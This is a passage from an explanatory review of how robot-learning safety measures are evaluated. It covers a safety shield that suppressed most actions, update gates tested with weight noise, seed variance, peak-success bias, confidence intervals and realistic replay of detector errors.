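The documentation also described four modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, but each had learned the entire task, and a clock switched control from one to the next every 62 steps. The regression-test study by the same group probably used the same arrangement. It mentions a boundary at 62 steps, and its best reaching skill completed the peg task alone in 88% of trials, which a skill that had learned only to reach could hardly do. The close match between single-skill and chain results in that study may therefore not hold for specialised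 skills.

Their safety shield did run, but the original test was misleading because it counted rule violations without recording whether the robot finished its task. The shield removed 98% to 100% of violations on five tasks and 35% on a sixth by replacing 75% to 100% of the robot's actions with no movement, because someone had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. The robot never finished a task with the shield on. However, without the shield it also never succeeded on five tasks, and it succeeded in only one of 50 episodes (2%) on the sixth, so the discarded actions are better evidence of harm than the success rates.

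Qin and colleagues also tested a gate that compares each new version with the old one over 30 episodes and rejects it if the average reward is more than 10% lower. They damaged 12 updates by adding random noise to the networks' weights, and the gate rejected all 12. This result was almost certain in advance, because they had chosen noise strong enough to lower the average reward by well over 10%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged updates, though some of these may have been worse than the version they replaced. A second safeguard reversed an update if the reward dropped by more than 15% once the update was in use. It caught 9 of the 12 damaged updates, and all three misses came from the same training run. In a later test with noise at most two-fifths as strong, it caught none.

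### Seeds, intervals and realistic noise

Retraining an agent with a different random seed can change the result more than the choice of method does. In the robot system just described, one method reached peak success rates of 73%, 23% and 70% with three seeds. With three seeds for each of two methods, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. The lowest p-value a two-sided exact test can give is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. Four seeds per method lower the minimum to 2/70, or 0.029.

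Peak success is also biased upward, for the same reason as the largest of several noisy value estimates. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50% and the experimenters tested it 20 times with 30 episodes each, the best of the 20 results would average about 67%. A fresh test of the chosen version removes this bias.

The number of episodes also limits precision. At a true success rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±18 points with 30 episodes, ±10 with 100 and ±4 with 512. Ratios can be even less certain. In the pipeline study, Llama-3.1-8B's retention was 0.67, but its fault-free accuracy was only 20%, and the interval for retention ran from 0.41 to 1.00. Running more episodes with the same trained agent does not replace training with more seeds. For example, the three missed updates in one training run are better evidence about that run than about the safeguard's general miss rate.

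Even a precise measurement of robustness can be irrelevant if the injected errors are unlike real ones. Independent noise is easy to generate, but it doesn't reproduce the way a detector in fog makes the same mistake many times in a row. Swapping in versions of a network from separate training runs imitates a bad update more realistically than randomly changing the network's weights. Engineers can also record a detector's actual errors and the conditions in which they occurred, then replay whole sequences so that errors that occurred together stay together. These recordings cover only the places the robot visited during recording, so an agent that has gone wrong may reach places where the detector makes errors that nobody has recorded.
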